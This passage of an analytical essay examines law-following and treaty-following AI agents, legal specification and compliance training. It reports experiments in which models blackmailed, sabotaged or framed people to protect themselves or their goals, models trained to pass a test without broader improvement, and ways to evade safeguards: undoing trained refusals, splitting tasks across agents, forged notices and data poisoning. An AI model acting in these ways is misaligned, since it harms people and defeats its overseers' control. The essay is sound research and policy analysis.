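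There are practical problems too. An agent needs a current record of later agreements, and negotiating records are often scattered or closed. The treaty should state its purpose clearly, because a bare list of prohibitions makes loopholes easier to find. The duty to consider other international law could lead to an almost endless search unless the treaty limits it.

AI systems have done fairly well at international law in tests. Judges in the 2025 Jessup moot court competition gave AI-written arguments average to superior scores without knowing that AI had written them, though they found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. More worryingly, an experiment by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary law but had not used it to reach their answers. That method looks at what states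 do and what they accept as law, whereas the models had drawn on sources such as reports by non-profit groups.

An adversary could also corrupt the evidence. The Pravda network, a pro-Russian group of websites, has published as many as 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence language models, and later tests found that leading chatbots repeated its false stories at least 33% of the time. A state could use the same method to spread false accounts of how the parties had applied a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that agents should accept only authenticated records of state practice.

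States can avoid some of these problems by writing their own rules of interpretation. Article 31 allows the parties to give a term a special meaning, which would help with terms like "self-replication" that have no settled legal definition. The treaty could also require agents to follow the practice of other treaty-following agents, which would make their interpretations more consistent but might spread mistakes.

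States could also give an arbitral body authority to settle what the treaty means. It could rule on both real disputes and hypothetical cases, so that agents had decisions to consult. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea is a partial precedent. The risk is that the arbitrators depart from what the states agreed and the states then leave. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body stopped functioning in 2019 after the United States blocked the appointment of new members because it thought the body had exceeded its role.

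### When an agent's act is the state's act

The main rules on state responsibility are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts widely treat them as customary law, although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army or ministries, and of bodies that it empowers to exercise governmental authority, even if they exceed their instructions. It is also responsible for what private parties do on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct that it later adopts as its own.

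In its commentary, the commission wrote that an act of state must involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that the word "some" leaves room for AI agents, since people deploy, configure and instruct them. They would not give agents legal personality, because a state might then blame the agent and avoid responsibility. They would instead treat an agent as an instrument of the state, because it depends entirely on the state's computing power and the state can stop it at any time.

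This seems to conflict with their warning that agents may act lawlessly, since a state that can't predict its agent may not control it. They answer that states control people mainly by threatening consequences, whereas a state can shut down a program while it is running. That distinction is fair, but being able to shut down a program helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

The legal category also matters, because the rule about exceeding instructions covers organs and empowered bodies but not private parties that a state merely directs. A treaty could avoid this argument by counting the acts of any AI agent a party deploys as that party's own. This would also close a loophole, since a clever agent might otherwise reason that the treaty binds states and not the agent itself, just as a private company can correctly say that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states and not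 companies.

### Mapping a grid supplier

Suppose State A and State B agree that their AI agents will not "enter the power-grid networks" of the other state. The aim stated in the preamble is to protect civilians from attacks on their electricity supply. An officer in A's intelligence service then asks an agent to gather information about a company in B that makes substation control equipment and maintains it remotely. The officer wants to know who works there, what software it uses and how it connects to its customers.

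The ordinary meaning of the text allows much of this. The agent doesn't enter any network by reading job advertisements. If it logs in to the company's maintenance server with a stolen password, it does enter a network, but perhaps not a power-grid network. If it then uses the maintenance link to enter a substation, it plainly breaches the treaty. Context might settle whether the server is covered. An annex that covered "systems with remote access to grid controls" would include it, while an annex that named only the companies operating the grid would suggest that A and B had left suppliers out.

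Without an annex, the treaty's purpose becomes important. Under the principle of effectiveness, an interpreter choosing between two possible readings should prefer the one that lets the treaty work. A ban that protected substations but not the server that controls them would be easy to get around, so the agent should probably refuse to log in to it.

It is much less clear that the purpose justifies refusing the whole job. A and B banned entry but not spying, and they may have left spying out deliberately, since most states spy and few want to give it up. An agent that refused to read job advertisements would be enforcing a term they had not negotiated. The officer may also have a harmless reason, such as checking whether A's own grid uses the same vulnerable equipment.

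The officer could also divide the work among agents that don't know the overall plan. One could list the staff, another could identify the software and a third could test passwords. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent may find its own step legal, or decide that only another agent's step makes the plan illegal.

Suppose an agent does log in, and engineers in B discover it. B has to show who ran the agent, which is often difficult after a cyberattack, and the law of state responsibility doesn't make this easier. If B traces the agent to A's intelligence service, A is probably responsible, even if the service exceeded its orders, because the service is an organ of the state. If a private contractor ran the agent, B must show that A instructed the contractor or controlled the operation. If B can't show either of these, it may have to argue that A failed to take reasonable steps to prevent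 harm from its territory, which is a weaker claim than a breach of the treaty.

### Ways to cheat

The simplest way for A to cheat is to show B a treaty-following agent and use a different one for the break-in. Maas and Olasunkanmi reply that a large data centre is hard to hide, because it uses a lot of electricity and rivals can look for it with satellites and spies. This reply works well for a secret programme with thousands of agents but poorly for the grid example, where one agent on a few rented servers might be enough.

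A could also alter its agents after B had approved them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss a similar proposal to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications of American AI models. They point out that anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo its trained refusals, so B would need evidence that A had not changed the model since the inspection. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that inspectors could compare a running model with the approved version, or that agents could regularly connect to a certified server that audits their legal judgements. Any such check would have to work against a state determined to evade it, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on doing so.

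These replies weaken one of the proposal's main attractions, which was less intrusive inspections. B might no longer need to see what A orders its agents to do, but it would need to examine the agents and be confident that there were no others. Maas and Olasunkanmi acknowledge that they have replaced one verification problem with another. Their proposal is more convincing if A intends to comply and both states mainly fear a faulty agent or an officer acting without permission.

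Another difficulty is ensuring that new models also follow treaties. An agent that helps build its successor could be instructed to pass this behaviour on, but Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that this might require giving the agent dangerously wide access and authority. Patell and Guest add that a technique for locking in the behaviour of every future model could just as easily lock in a bad principle.

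The parties could also follow the treaty and still disagree about what it means. Government lawyers already look for defensible readings that favour their own side, and A might want its agents to do the same. A's agents could then decide that the treaty doesn't cover the equipment supplier, while B's decide that it does. According to Maas and Olasunkanmi, whether this causes trouble may depend partly on how willing the parties are to overlook minor differences, but B is unlikely to consider this one minor. An arbitral ruling would settle the question. So would O'Keefe's rule that agents should resolve ambiguity in favour of more constraint, although they might then refuse a lot of harmless work. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether law-following agents should give priority to a law's text or its purpose, and the two states would have to choose the same answer.

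### Limiting development instead

Other proposed treaties limit the development of AI and don't depend on how agents behave. The most detailed is *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who believe that AI far more capable than people would probably kill everyone. The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations a computer performs. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than developers used for some leading models in 2025, and bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further. States must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance to a new international agency, which can monitor them, pause them or refuse permission, while smaller runs need no approval.

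The draft would also give states 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared facilities that the agency could inspect. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and would need roughly two years to perform 10²⁴. Small unmonitored clusters are therefore too slow to be much use for an illegal training run.

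Inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can judge whether an agent reads a treaty honestly. The draft would also limit the danger from systems that nobody knows how to control, for which a promise about their conduct means little. But states would give up many of the benefits of more capable AI, and they may find the required inspections at least as intrusive as those for treaty-following agents. A limit on computation becomes less effective as training methods improve, so the draft also restricts some research. It would do little to protect B's power grid, because existing models can already attack networks and the limits mainly prevent stronger ones.

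A treaty that limits development also needs a way to relax its limits or let states leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw early in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about the shortest time it has taken to build a frontier data centre so far. The notice would give the remaining members some time to react if an outsider started to catch up. Finke assumes that states can't switch off each other's computers, so their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations.

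Treaty-following agents might hold a state to its notice period more firmly, since they would keep refusing actions the treaty forbids until it had ended for that state. They would need a reliable way to verify that it had ended, or an officer could get them to take those actions early by forging a notice of withdrawal.

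## How is a legal rule turned into a specification a machine can follow?

A treaty about power grids and a German traffic rule are both written for people, so an engineer who turns either into a specification has to state explicitly what a human reader would fill in without thinking. Kolt and colleagues set out the main decisions: whose law the system should follow, which parts of it, how to interpret them, and how much assurance of compliance to demand.

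### Whose law, which rules, what reading

The choice of law is easy for a car, which follows the law of the place it is in and can find its location by satellite. An online agent might follow the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer, deployer or user is based, or where the people it affects live. Kolt and colleagues suggest that the agent could identify the relevant country from location data and any contract that names a governing law, then consult a regularly updated database of that country's laws. But a contract between two companies that chooses English law for their deal can't make English law govern the privacy of a Brazilian whose data their agent collects. A developer that makes the choice alone also has an incentive to pick a country with lenient laws.

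Even within one country, finding the rules that apply takes work. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divided five Chinese traffic documents into 310 provisions and tested how well a small language model could match each provision to the road situations it covers. Without extra training, the model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. It tended to link any provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections, because the two usually go together on real roads. A car relying on these matches would obey rules that don't apply to it. After ordinary fine-tuning, 87% of the proposed matches were correct, but the model missed most of the ones it should have found, so a car relying on it would break rules that do apply. The paper's own method, which learns a short prompt for each of 227 categories of road situation,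 found 95% of the correct matches, and 76% of the matches it proposed were correct, though a larger model might need less help.

The specifier also has to choose a method of interpretation. Textualists give the words of a rule their ordinary meaning, while purposivists ask what the rule is for. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a system told to "respect privacy" whose user wants it to work out who runs an anonymous account from public information. A narrow reading might allow this, since all the evidence is public. A purposive reading probably wouldn't, because people use anonymous accounts to stop others from putting that evidence together. If the developer doesn't choose a method, the model will use whatever method it picked up in training.

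A formal guarantee holds only if its assumptions do, even though it sounds much better than a stated error rate. *SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system that mathematically checks the manoeuvres a language model proposes for a car. The paper stresses that the strength of the guarantee depends on how accurately the system predicts what other drivers will do.

### A distance rule in temporal logic

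German law generally requires drivers to leave enough distance to stop safely even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, but it doesn't specify that distance in metres. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues note in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* that engineers express a car's behaviour as position, velocity and acceleration, while traffic rules use vague concepts such as a safe distance.

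Temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true at which times, is one way to close the gap. Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, used it for German motorway rules. They first extracted each rule from statutes, court decisions and legal commentary, and then restated it in precise ordinary language that a lawyer could check. Next they defined building blocks such as "in the same lane", and finally they combined these into a formula. Lin and colleagues use a simple version of the distance rule, which looks like this with shortened names:

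**G**(vehicle in front → gap > d)

**G** means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then". The safe distance d is

d = v²/(2b) − v_p²/(2b_p) + v·t

where v is the car's speed, b is the hardest it can brake and t is its reaction time. The symbols v_p and b_p are the speed and hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. The first term is the distance the car needs to stop once it starts braking, and the last is how far it travels before that. The middle term is subtracted because the vehicle ahead also moves forward while it stops.

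Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. Maierhofer and colleagues assume that the car brakes at up to 10 m/s² and reacts in 0.3 seconds, and that the vehicle ahead brakes at up to 10.5 m/s². The safe distance is then 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11.1 metres.

That is much closer than the 54 metres German drivers would learn to leave here, which is half their speedometer reading in metres. The heavier fines for tailgating start below a quarter of the reading, or 27 metres. A car that reacts and brakes as the formula assumes could stop in time, so the formula isn't wrong. But the result depends on numbers that no legislator chose. If the car can brake at only 6 m/s², the figure Lin and colleagues use, the distance rises to 41.1 metres. With the original braking rate and a more human reaction time of one second, it is 32.1 metres.

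### The exceptions

Under the simple formula, a car would break the law whenever somebody else pulled in just ahead of it. Maierhofer and colleagues therefore added a grace period of three seconds:

**G**(same lane ∧ vehicle in front ∧ ¬**O**[0, 3 s](cut-in ∧ **P**(¬cut-in)) → gap > d)

Here ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", **O**[0, 3 s] means "at some time in the last three seconds" and **P** means "at the previous moment". The part after **O** is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when a cut-in is happening but wasn't a moment earlier. The distance rule is then switched off for three seconds. The plain-language version says the car must use this time to recover a safe distance, but the formula doesn't require a safe distance until the three seconds are up. A car could therefore accelerate towards the vehicle that had cut in during that time and still comply with this rule.

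Other rules needed longer lists. A car generally may not drive faster than the traffic to its left, with exceptions for congested or slow traffic, for lanes with a broad marking between them, and for cars on a slip road. These exceptions need their own definitions. Congestion, for instance, means at least three vehicles ahead in the lane travelling at 10 km/h or less.

The ban on braking hard without a reason shows how easily a drafter can miss something. Under the formula, only other vehicles can justify hard braking, so a car that brakes hard for a deer in an empty lane would break the rule. German courts have generally accepted braking hard for a deer but not for a squirrel, so a correct exception would have to specify the size of the animal.

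Rules can also conflict. In one of Lin and colleagues' simulations, a car approached a junction too fast to satisfy both the distance rule and the ban on unnecessary hard braking. The system fell back on an emergency stop, which was lawful only because the programmers had defined emergency stops as a justification for braking hard.

Maierhofer and colleagues used their formulas to check recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles with human drivers. About 63% kept the safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limit and 37% obeyed every rule tested. Police and courts overlook many violations like these, and sometimes they should. Kolt and colleagues mention a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency. A formula would still count this as a violation unless somebody has written in an exception.

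The main advantage of a formula is that two inspectors with the same data and parameters will get the same answer. Temporal logic can also measure how far a car is from breaking a rule, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025). The paper adds that some early projects used deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, to handle rules that a driver may break with good reason.

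The drawback is that this takes a lot of expert labour, which starts again whenever the law changes. Language models can do some of it. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules about solid white lines, taken from German court decisions, into the logic programming language Prolog. Their best prompt made the model identify who was doing what, then describe the scene, then write the code. The model got 15 rules right with this prompt, compared with 12 when the prompt gave 19 worked examples and asked for the code directly. With only 20 rules, that is a small difference, and newer models than GPT-4.1 would probably do better. Somebody still has to check the code for mistakes, because code that misstates a rule can run without errors.

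### Rules in ordinary language

A developer can avoid translation by giving the model the rule as written and relying on the model to interpret it. This works better in situations nobody foresaw, and when a legislature amends the rule, the developer can update the text. But the developer no longer controls exactly how the model interprets the rule.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) describe an example in which GPT-4 made two opposite decisions, each based on a possible reading of the word "harm". GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Asimov's law that a robot may not harm a human or allow one to come to harm. A couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, apparently unaware of the lockdown. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety, then later released them because it judged that keeping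 them there would do more harm than good.

To measure the problem, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023. They asked five open-weight models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that requires a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", the models disagreed in over 85% of conversations. The test was a little unfair, since Anthropic wrote the rules for choosing the better of two replies, not for judging a single reply. But a legislator who writes "fair" or "harmful" into a statute for AI agents should expect similar disagreement.

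He and colleagues measured disagreement by its entropy. With two possible verdicts, this is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the share of interpreters who think the reply complies. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if they split evenly. One dissenter among twelve gives about 0.41.

They tried two remedies. The first was to tell all five models to use the same method of interpretation, chosen from twelve that they based on legal practice, including a narrow reading and a broad one. They tested this on the five rules that had divided the models most, and the models disagreed most, or nearly so, when they had no such instruction. The improvement varied, though, and for the rule about humanity's benefit, only a few of the twelve methods helped.

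The second remedy was to rewrite the rules. One model, prompted with each of the twelve methods in turn, simulated twelve interpreters, while another model searched for wording they would agree on. In one version, the searching model was also rewarded for staying close to the original text. The table shows the best results for five rules on 5,000 conversations not used in the search.

| Original wording | Revised wording | Entropy before | Entropy after |
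| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "discourage and oppose torture" and other cruelty | "not promote or condone" it | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy" and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "respect the right to freedom of thought" and other freedoms | contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |
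| "minimize long-term risks for humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are large improvements, but the first three revisions turn a duty to do something into a duty not to do something. A pasta recipe doesn't oppose torture, so interpreters could reasonably disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it certainly meets the new one because it doesn't condone torture. The new rule is easier to apply partly because it demands less. Most of the seven people who compared the versions saw no substantial change in meaning, though a lawyer probably would see one.

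He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgments may not match what the rule's author intended. The twelve interpreters were also one model given twelve sets of instructions, so it is unclear how well the rewritten rules would work across different models.

### Tests with a pass mark

A regulator can also specify behaviour through test cases instead of a definition. It lists cases with correct answers and requires a minimum score, as China does for chatbots. Courts develop the law in a similar way, one dispute at a time. This method suits concepts that people recognise more easily than they define, and the regulator doesn't need to understand how the system works inside.

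The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues lists questions to ask about any such test: whether the cases resemble real use, how subjective the answers are, whether those answers will stay correct, whether the questions might leak into training data, and whether developers could game the test in some other way. Legal tests are especially likely to go out of date because a single court ruling can make a correct answer wrong.

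To show with 95% confidence that a system breaks a rule less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 cases in a row without a breach. A system can also pass every case on the list and fail at a speed or distance between them, whereas a rule written as a formula covers all of them.

A formula is the best choice for a measurable rule like the one on distance, with tests to check that lawyers agree with its results. "Respect privacy" has to stay in ordinary language, but tests can specify how it applies in common cases. Many systems will combine these forms. For example, Lin and colleagues use a language model to propose manoeuvres and formulas to reject the illegal ones. They also tried adding three traffic rules to GPT-4o's prompt, but this only slightly increased how often its first suggestion was safe.

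### Reasonable care

The law often requires "reasonable" care because legislators can't list every precaution. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed something close to a formula, in which a person is negligent if they didn't take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a company doesn't fit its delivery robot with a €300 sensor that would have removed a 1% chance of a €50,000 injury. The expected loss is €500, so the company was negligent under this test. A machine could do this calculation instantly if it had the cost of the precaution and the size and probability of the harm.

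But jurors don't seem to think this way. O'Keefe and colleagues describe a study in which people judging negligence cared much more about how common a precaution was than about its cost or effectiveness, although most scholars favour the economic test. Language models had the same tendency. If hardly any companies fitted the sensor, both jurors and models would probably be lenient. Other studies found further similarities and some differences, which sometimes depended on the model.

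One could therefore specify reasonable care as whatever a model predicts ordinary people would consider reasonable. The evidence makes this plausible for common situations but is weaker for unusual ones, where an agent most needs guidance. The standard could also become circular. Once AI agents make most deliveries, the usual precautions will be the ones the agents take, so a standard based on custom will count those precautions as reasonable.

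Some scholars think the human standard is too low for machines. One proposal in the workshop report would call an AI system's behaviour unreasonable if the system caused injuries more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same thing. Regulators could measure that, but the standard wouldn't tell an agent what to do in a particular case. Somebody would also always fail it, however safe everyone became, because some injury rates must be above average unless all of them are identical.

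### Knowledge and intent

People disagree about whether software can know or intend anything, and their different views suggest different specifications. Realists hold that an intention is a real state inside the system that helps cause its actions, while interpretivists hold that a system intends something if that best explains its behaviour across many situations.

An agent might tell investors that a start-up earned €4 million when its accounts show €2 million. An interpretivist tester would vary the circumstances and observe what the agent reports. If it reports €2 million whenever investors can check the accounts and €4 million whenever they can't, deception is a good explanation. A realist tester would look inside the model for a representation of the true figure and check whether it contributed to the false one. The easiest way to do this is to read the model's written reasoning, but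 Kolt and colleagues warn that such methods are often unreliable and don't adequately capture the reasons for an output.

The interpretivist approach is more practical for now, and it resembles how courts infer a person's intent from conduct. Its weakness is that different causes can produce the same behaviour. For example, a model that had only learned to imitate optimistic investor presentations and cautious tax returns might show the same pattern as a fraudster. The realist approach could in principle distinguish the two.

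O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a reasonable-person test for machines. The test would avoid the dispute, but it makes a mistake harder to distinguish from a fraud, and that distinction matters a great deal when a court sets the penalty.

An agent also has to judge its user's intentions, since knowingly helping with a crime is often a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an agent might learn in training that men commit more violent crime than women, and then refuse a man's request it would have granted a woman. This could breach discrimination law even if nobody told the agent to consider sex. The specification should therefore say what counts as evidence of a bad intention and what doesn't.

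### Proportionality in war

The ban on attacks that cause excessive civilian harm seems like it could be written as a formula in which an attack is illegal if C > k × A, where C is the expected harm to civilians, A is the military advantage, and k is how much harm each unit of advantage can justify.

Armies already estimate C from the weapon's blast, the type of building and the number of people likely to be nearby. These estimates can be badly wrong, but the quantity being estimated is clear. A is much harder to estimate because the law counts only a "concrete and direct" advantage, which depends on the commander's plan. Destroying a bridge may give a large advantage the night before an enemy division crosses it and almost none the next day, though the bridge looks the same to a drone.

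Nobody has agreed on a value for k either. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes prosecutor thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh military advantage and harm to civilians differently. A model could learn k from past attacks, but it would then copy whatever the army had done, lawful or not.

A weapon can, however, apply a limit that a commander has already set. The commander might approve attacks on rocket launchers in one valley until 6 a.m., provided the expected number of civilian deaths is zero. This limit is stricter than the law, and an enemy could exploit it by parking launchers beside houses. A higher limit is dangerous unless it applies to one target, because a general limit of five would let the weapon kill five civilians to destroy a lorry. When the limit is zero or set for one target, the commander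 makes the comparison the law requires, and the weapon only checks that expected civilian deaths are within the limit.

### When the law is unclear

Suppose a company's AI agent must decide whether it may collect people's public profiles to find customers, and local law is unsettled. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law, predict what a court would decide, or ask a human.

An AI agent can quickly interpret any rule itself. But the five models in He and colleagues' experiments tended to read rules broadly, though this varied by model and by rule. A company that switched model suppliers might therefore unknowingly change how its agent interprets the law. An agent trained to satisfy users may also favour whichever reading lets it carry out the task.

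Predicting how a court would rule gives the agent an outside standard, and testers can score its predictions against real judgments. But those judgments are flawed data. O'Keefe and colleagues note that judges often leave part of their reasoning out of their opinions. Clear cases also tend to settle early, so judgments are an unrepresentative sample of disputes. Somebody also has to choose how likely a court's approval must be before the agent acts. A 70% chance may be enough for sending an email that the company can apologise for, but not for deleting medical records.

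Relying on prediction also favours existing law. In 1950 a good predictor would probably have expected American courts to uphold racial segregation in schools, which the Supreme Court ruled unconstitutional in 1954. If agents refuse to do anything that courts would probably forbid, courts will hear fewer test cases and have fewer chances to reconsider existing law.

Legal rules that never reach a court are hard to turn into a specification. When members of Congress sued over President Clinton's bombing of Yugoslavia, the courts held that the members had no standing and never decided whether the bombing was legal. An agent that asked whether a court would stop the president could correctly answer no, and so treat a legal limit as if it didn't exist. The agent should instead ask how a court would rule if it had to decide the question, although there would be no judgments to test the answer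 against. A panel like the arbitral body proposed for treaties could supply such judgments.

Asking a human is the most cautious option, and agency law sometimes requires human agents to do it. Boeglin notes that OpenAI designed ChatGPT's agent to request permission before any consequential action. He thinks this may be wise at an early stage, but that it won't always be possible and that an assistant that keeps asking won't be very useful. O'Keefe and colleagues make the same point about consulting a lawyer on every legal question.

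Users can clarify what they want, but they can't make an illegal act legal, and whoever gave the order usually hopes to hear that it is legal. Legal questions should go to someone with less at stake, and there must be few enough that this person thinks about each one.

A sensible specification would use all three methods. The agent could rely on its own reading where the text and past decisions are clear. It could predict a court's ruling where such disputes do reach court and the company can undo a mistake. It would ask a human when the damage would be permanent or when a court is unlikely ever to rule. The specification must also state what the agent does while it waits for an answer. The company's agent can simply leave the profiles alone, but a car at 108 km/h has to act, so its designers must decide in advance how it will come to a safe stop.

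## How can a system be made to comply?

Once a rule has a specification, engineers can build it into an AI system at several points. They can train the model on the written rule, keep dangerous material out of the training data, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or check each action before it takes effect. Training can cover vague rules and situations nobody foresaw, but no developer can guarantee that the model will follow what it learned. A check outside the model is more dependable if the rule depends on facts the check can detect.

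### Training on written rules

For years, developers taught models how to behave mainly by having people compare answers and rewarding the model for the kind those people preferred. Developers didn't train the model on the instructions given to raters, so it had to learn the rules from the ratings. Leading developers now also train models on the rules themselves. OpenAI publishes its rules as the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude.

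In 2024 OpenAI described a method called deliberative alignment. A model gets a request and the relevant policy, and writes out how the policy applies before it answers. A second model with access to the policy grades these attempts, and the developer keeps the good ones. The developer then deletes the policy from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining text, so that it learns to recall and reason about the policy without seeing it. Further training rewards answers that the second model rates as compliant.

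Anthropic introduces its rules before training a model on conversations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes training a model first on machine-written documents about the constitution, including stories about AI systems that behave well. These documents taught the constitution's content better than questions and answers containing the same information. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values if the documents had described different specifications. A model can therefore learn different lessons from the same examples of good behaviour, depending on the written rules it was trained on first.

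OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents treat the law differently. The Model Spec, in the versions OpenAI published in 2025, includes a rule to comply with applicable laws, which deployers and users can't override. The rule covers illegal actions as well as illegal content. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 instead lists the rule of law among many values that Claude should weigh. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make biological weapons, and it tells Claude not to help deployers act illegally against their own users. It also says Claude should refuse to do some terrible things that the law allows, as a person of conscience would. OpenAI's rule is closer to law-following AI, but the word "applicable" leaves open whose law the model should follow and how to interpret it. Anthropic's approach would cope better with an unjust law, but makes it harder to predict when Claude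 will obey an ordinary one.

### How far training carries over

Training examples cover only some of the situations in which a legal rule applies. Kutasov and colleagues studied this gap using fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime to protect itself or its goal. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained it on different sets of examples, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

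| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| More dilemmas of that second kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

Examples that showed good behaviour without giving good reasons for it helped surprisingly little. To get better reasons, Kutasov and colleagues gave extra instructions to the model that wrote the examples. The most effective instructions were to work openly within established rules, and to object to an unjust rule but leave the decision to people. For the advice examples, Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour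 rate was 19%.

Another problem with training on near-copies of the test was that it reduced misbehaviour on the test but not in separate, broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. If a regulator publishes its test questions, a company could train its model on near-copies of them and pass, and the model might be hardly any more law-abiding.

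In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the texts were about blackmail. The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. But those tasks were also meant to make the model harmless. An agent that practises closing sales or winning contracts may be rewarded for harmful behaviour, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent it from learning to cheat.

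None of this tested whether models obey the law because it is the law. Blackmail is a crime, but a model with decent values would avoid it without knowing any criminal law. Good values aren't enough to work out many other legal rules, such as a firm's duty to report an incident within 72 hours or to get a licence before exporting a certain chip. Training a model on reasons should help most with laws that forbid obvious wrongs. For more arbitrary rules, the model also needs the current legal text, which the deployer can supply when the agent runs.

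Other evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training fixes for ten known failures, including deception. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic did not test whether the gains last after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. These findings are compatible, since a few carefully designed kinds of training can generalize well even if most don't. But if a legislature required developers to train their models to obey the law, nobody could yet predict the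 result.

Lindsey also reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. That weakens one reason for teaching a model to reason about a policy, which is that people can read the reasoning to see whether the model applied the policy at all.

### Filters and missing knowledge

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that checks text entering or leaving the main model. An input filter can stop a request for help with a weapon before the main model processes it, and an output filter can block the answer before the user sees it. Deployers can update a filter without retraining the main model, which is useful when the law changes.

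Filters work best when the content alone shows whether it breaks a rule. Anthropic uses them against requests for help with biological weapons and, as The Decoder reports, against advanced requests about offensive hacking. Filters can't check outside facts, such as whether someone consented to an image or where a share tip came from.

Filters also have to withstand people trying to get past them, so their accuracy on ordinary traffic overstates the protection they give. Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses in its filters. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met its goal of building an automated system that finds as much as the programme's hundreds of participants combined.

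Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026.

Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports Moonshot's own test of how well a model exploits real software flaws. The released version solved 81% of the tasks, while a version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%, so the cuts doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the earlier Kimi K3 had solved only 33.3%, so the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. This is probably because hacking draws on the same skills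 as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

Removing knowledge from a model should work better for specific facts, such as how to produce a nerve agent, than for a general skill. It suits bans on spreading dangerous knowledge but is little use for most other laws. A model that had never read about fraud could still write a misleading invoice, and would be worse at recognising one. Removal also denies the knowledge to people with a good reason to want it, such as a company testing its own defences. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described a possible compromise, which confines knowledge with both good and bad uses to parts of the model that a developer can switch off, or leave on for a user such as a licensed laboratory.

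### Checks before each action

Runtime enforcement puts software between an AI agent and its tools. The software checks the actions the agent proposes and allows only those that pass. This works well for rules about actions, which training and filters enforce less reliably.

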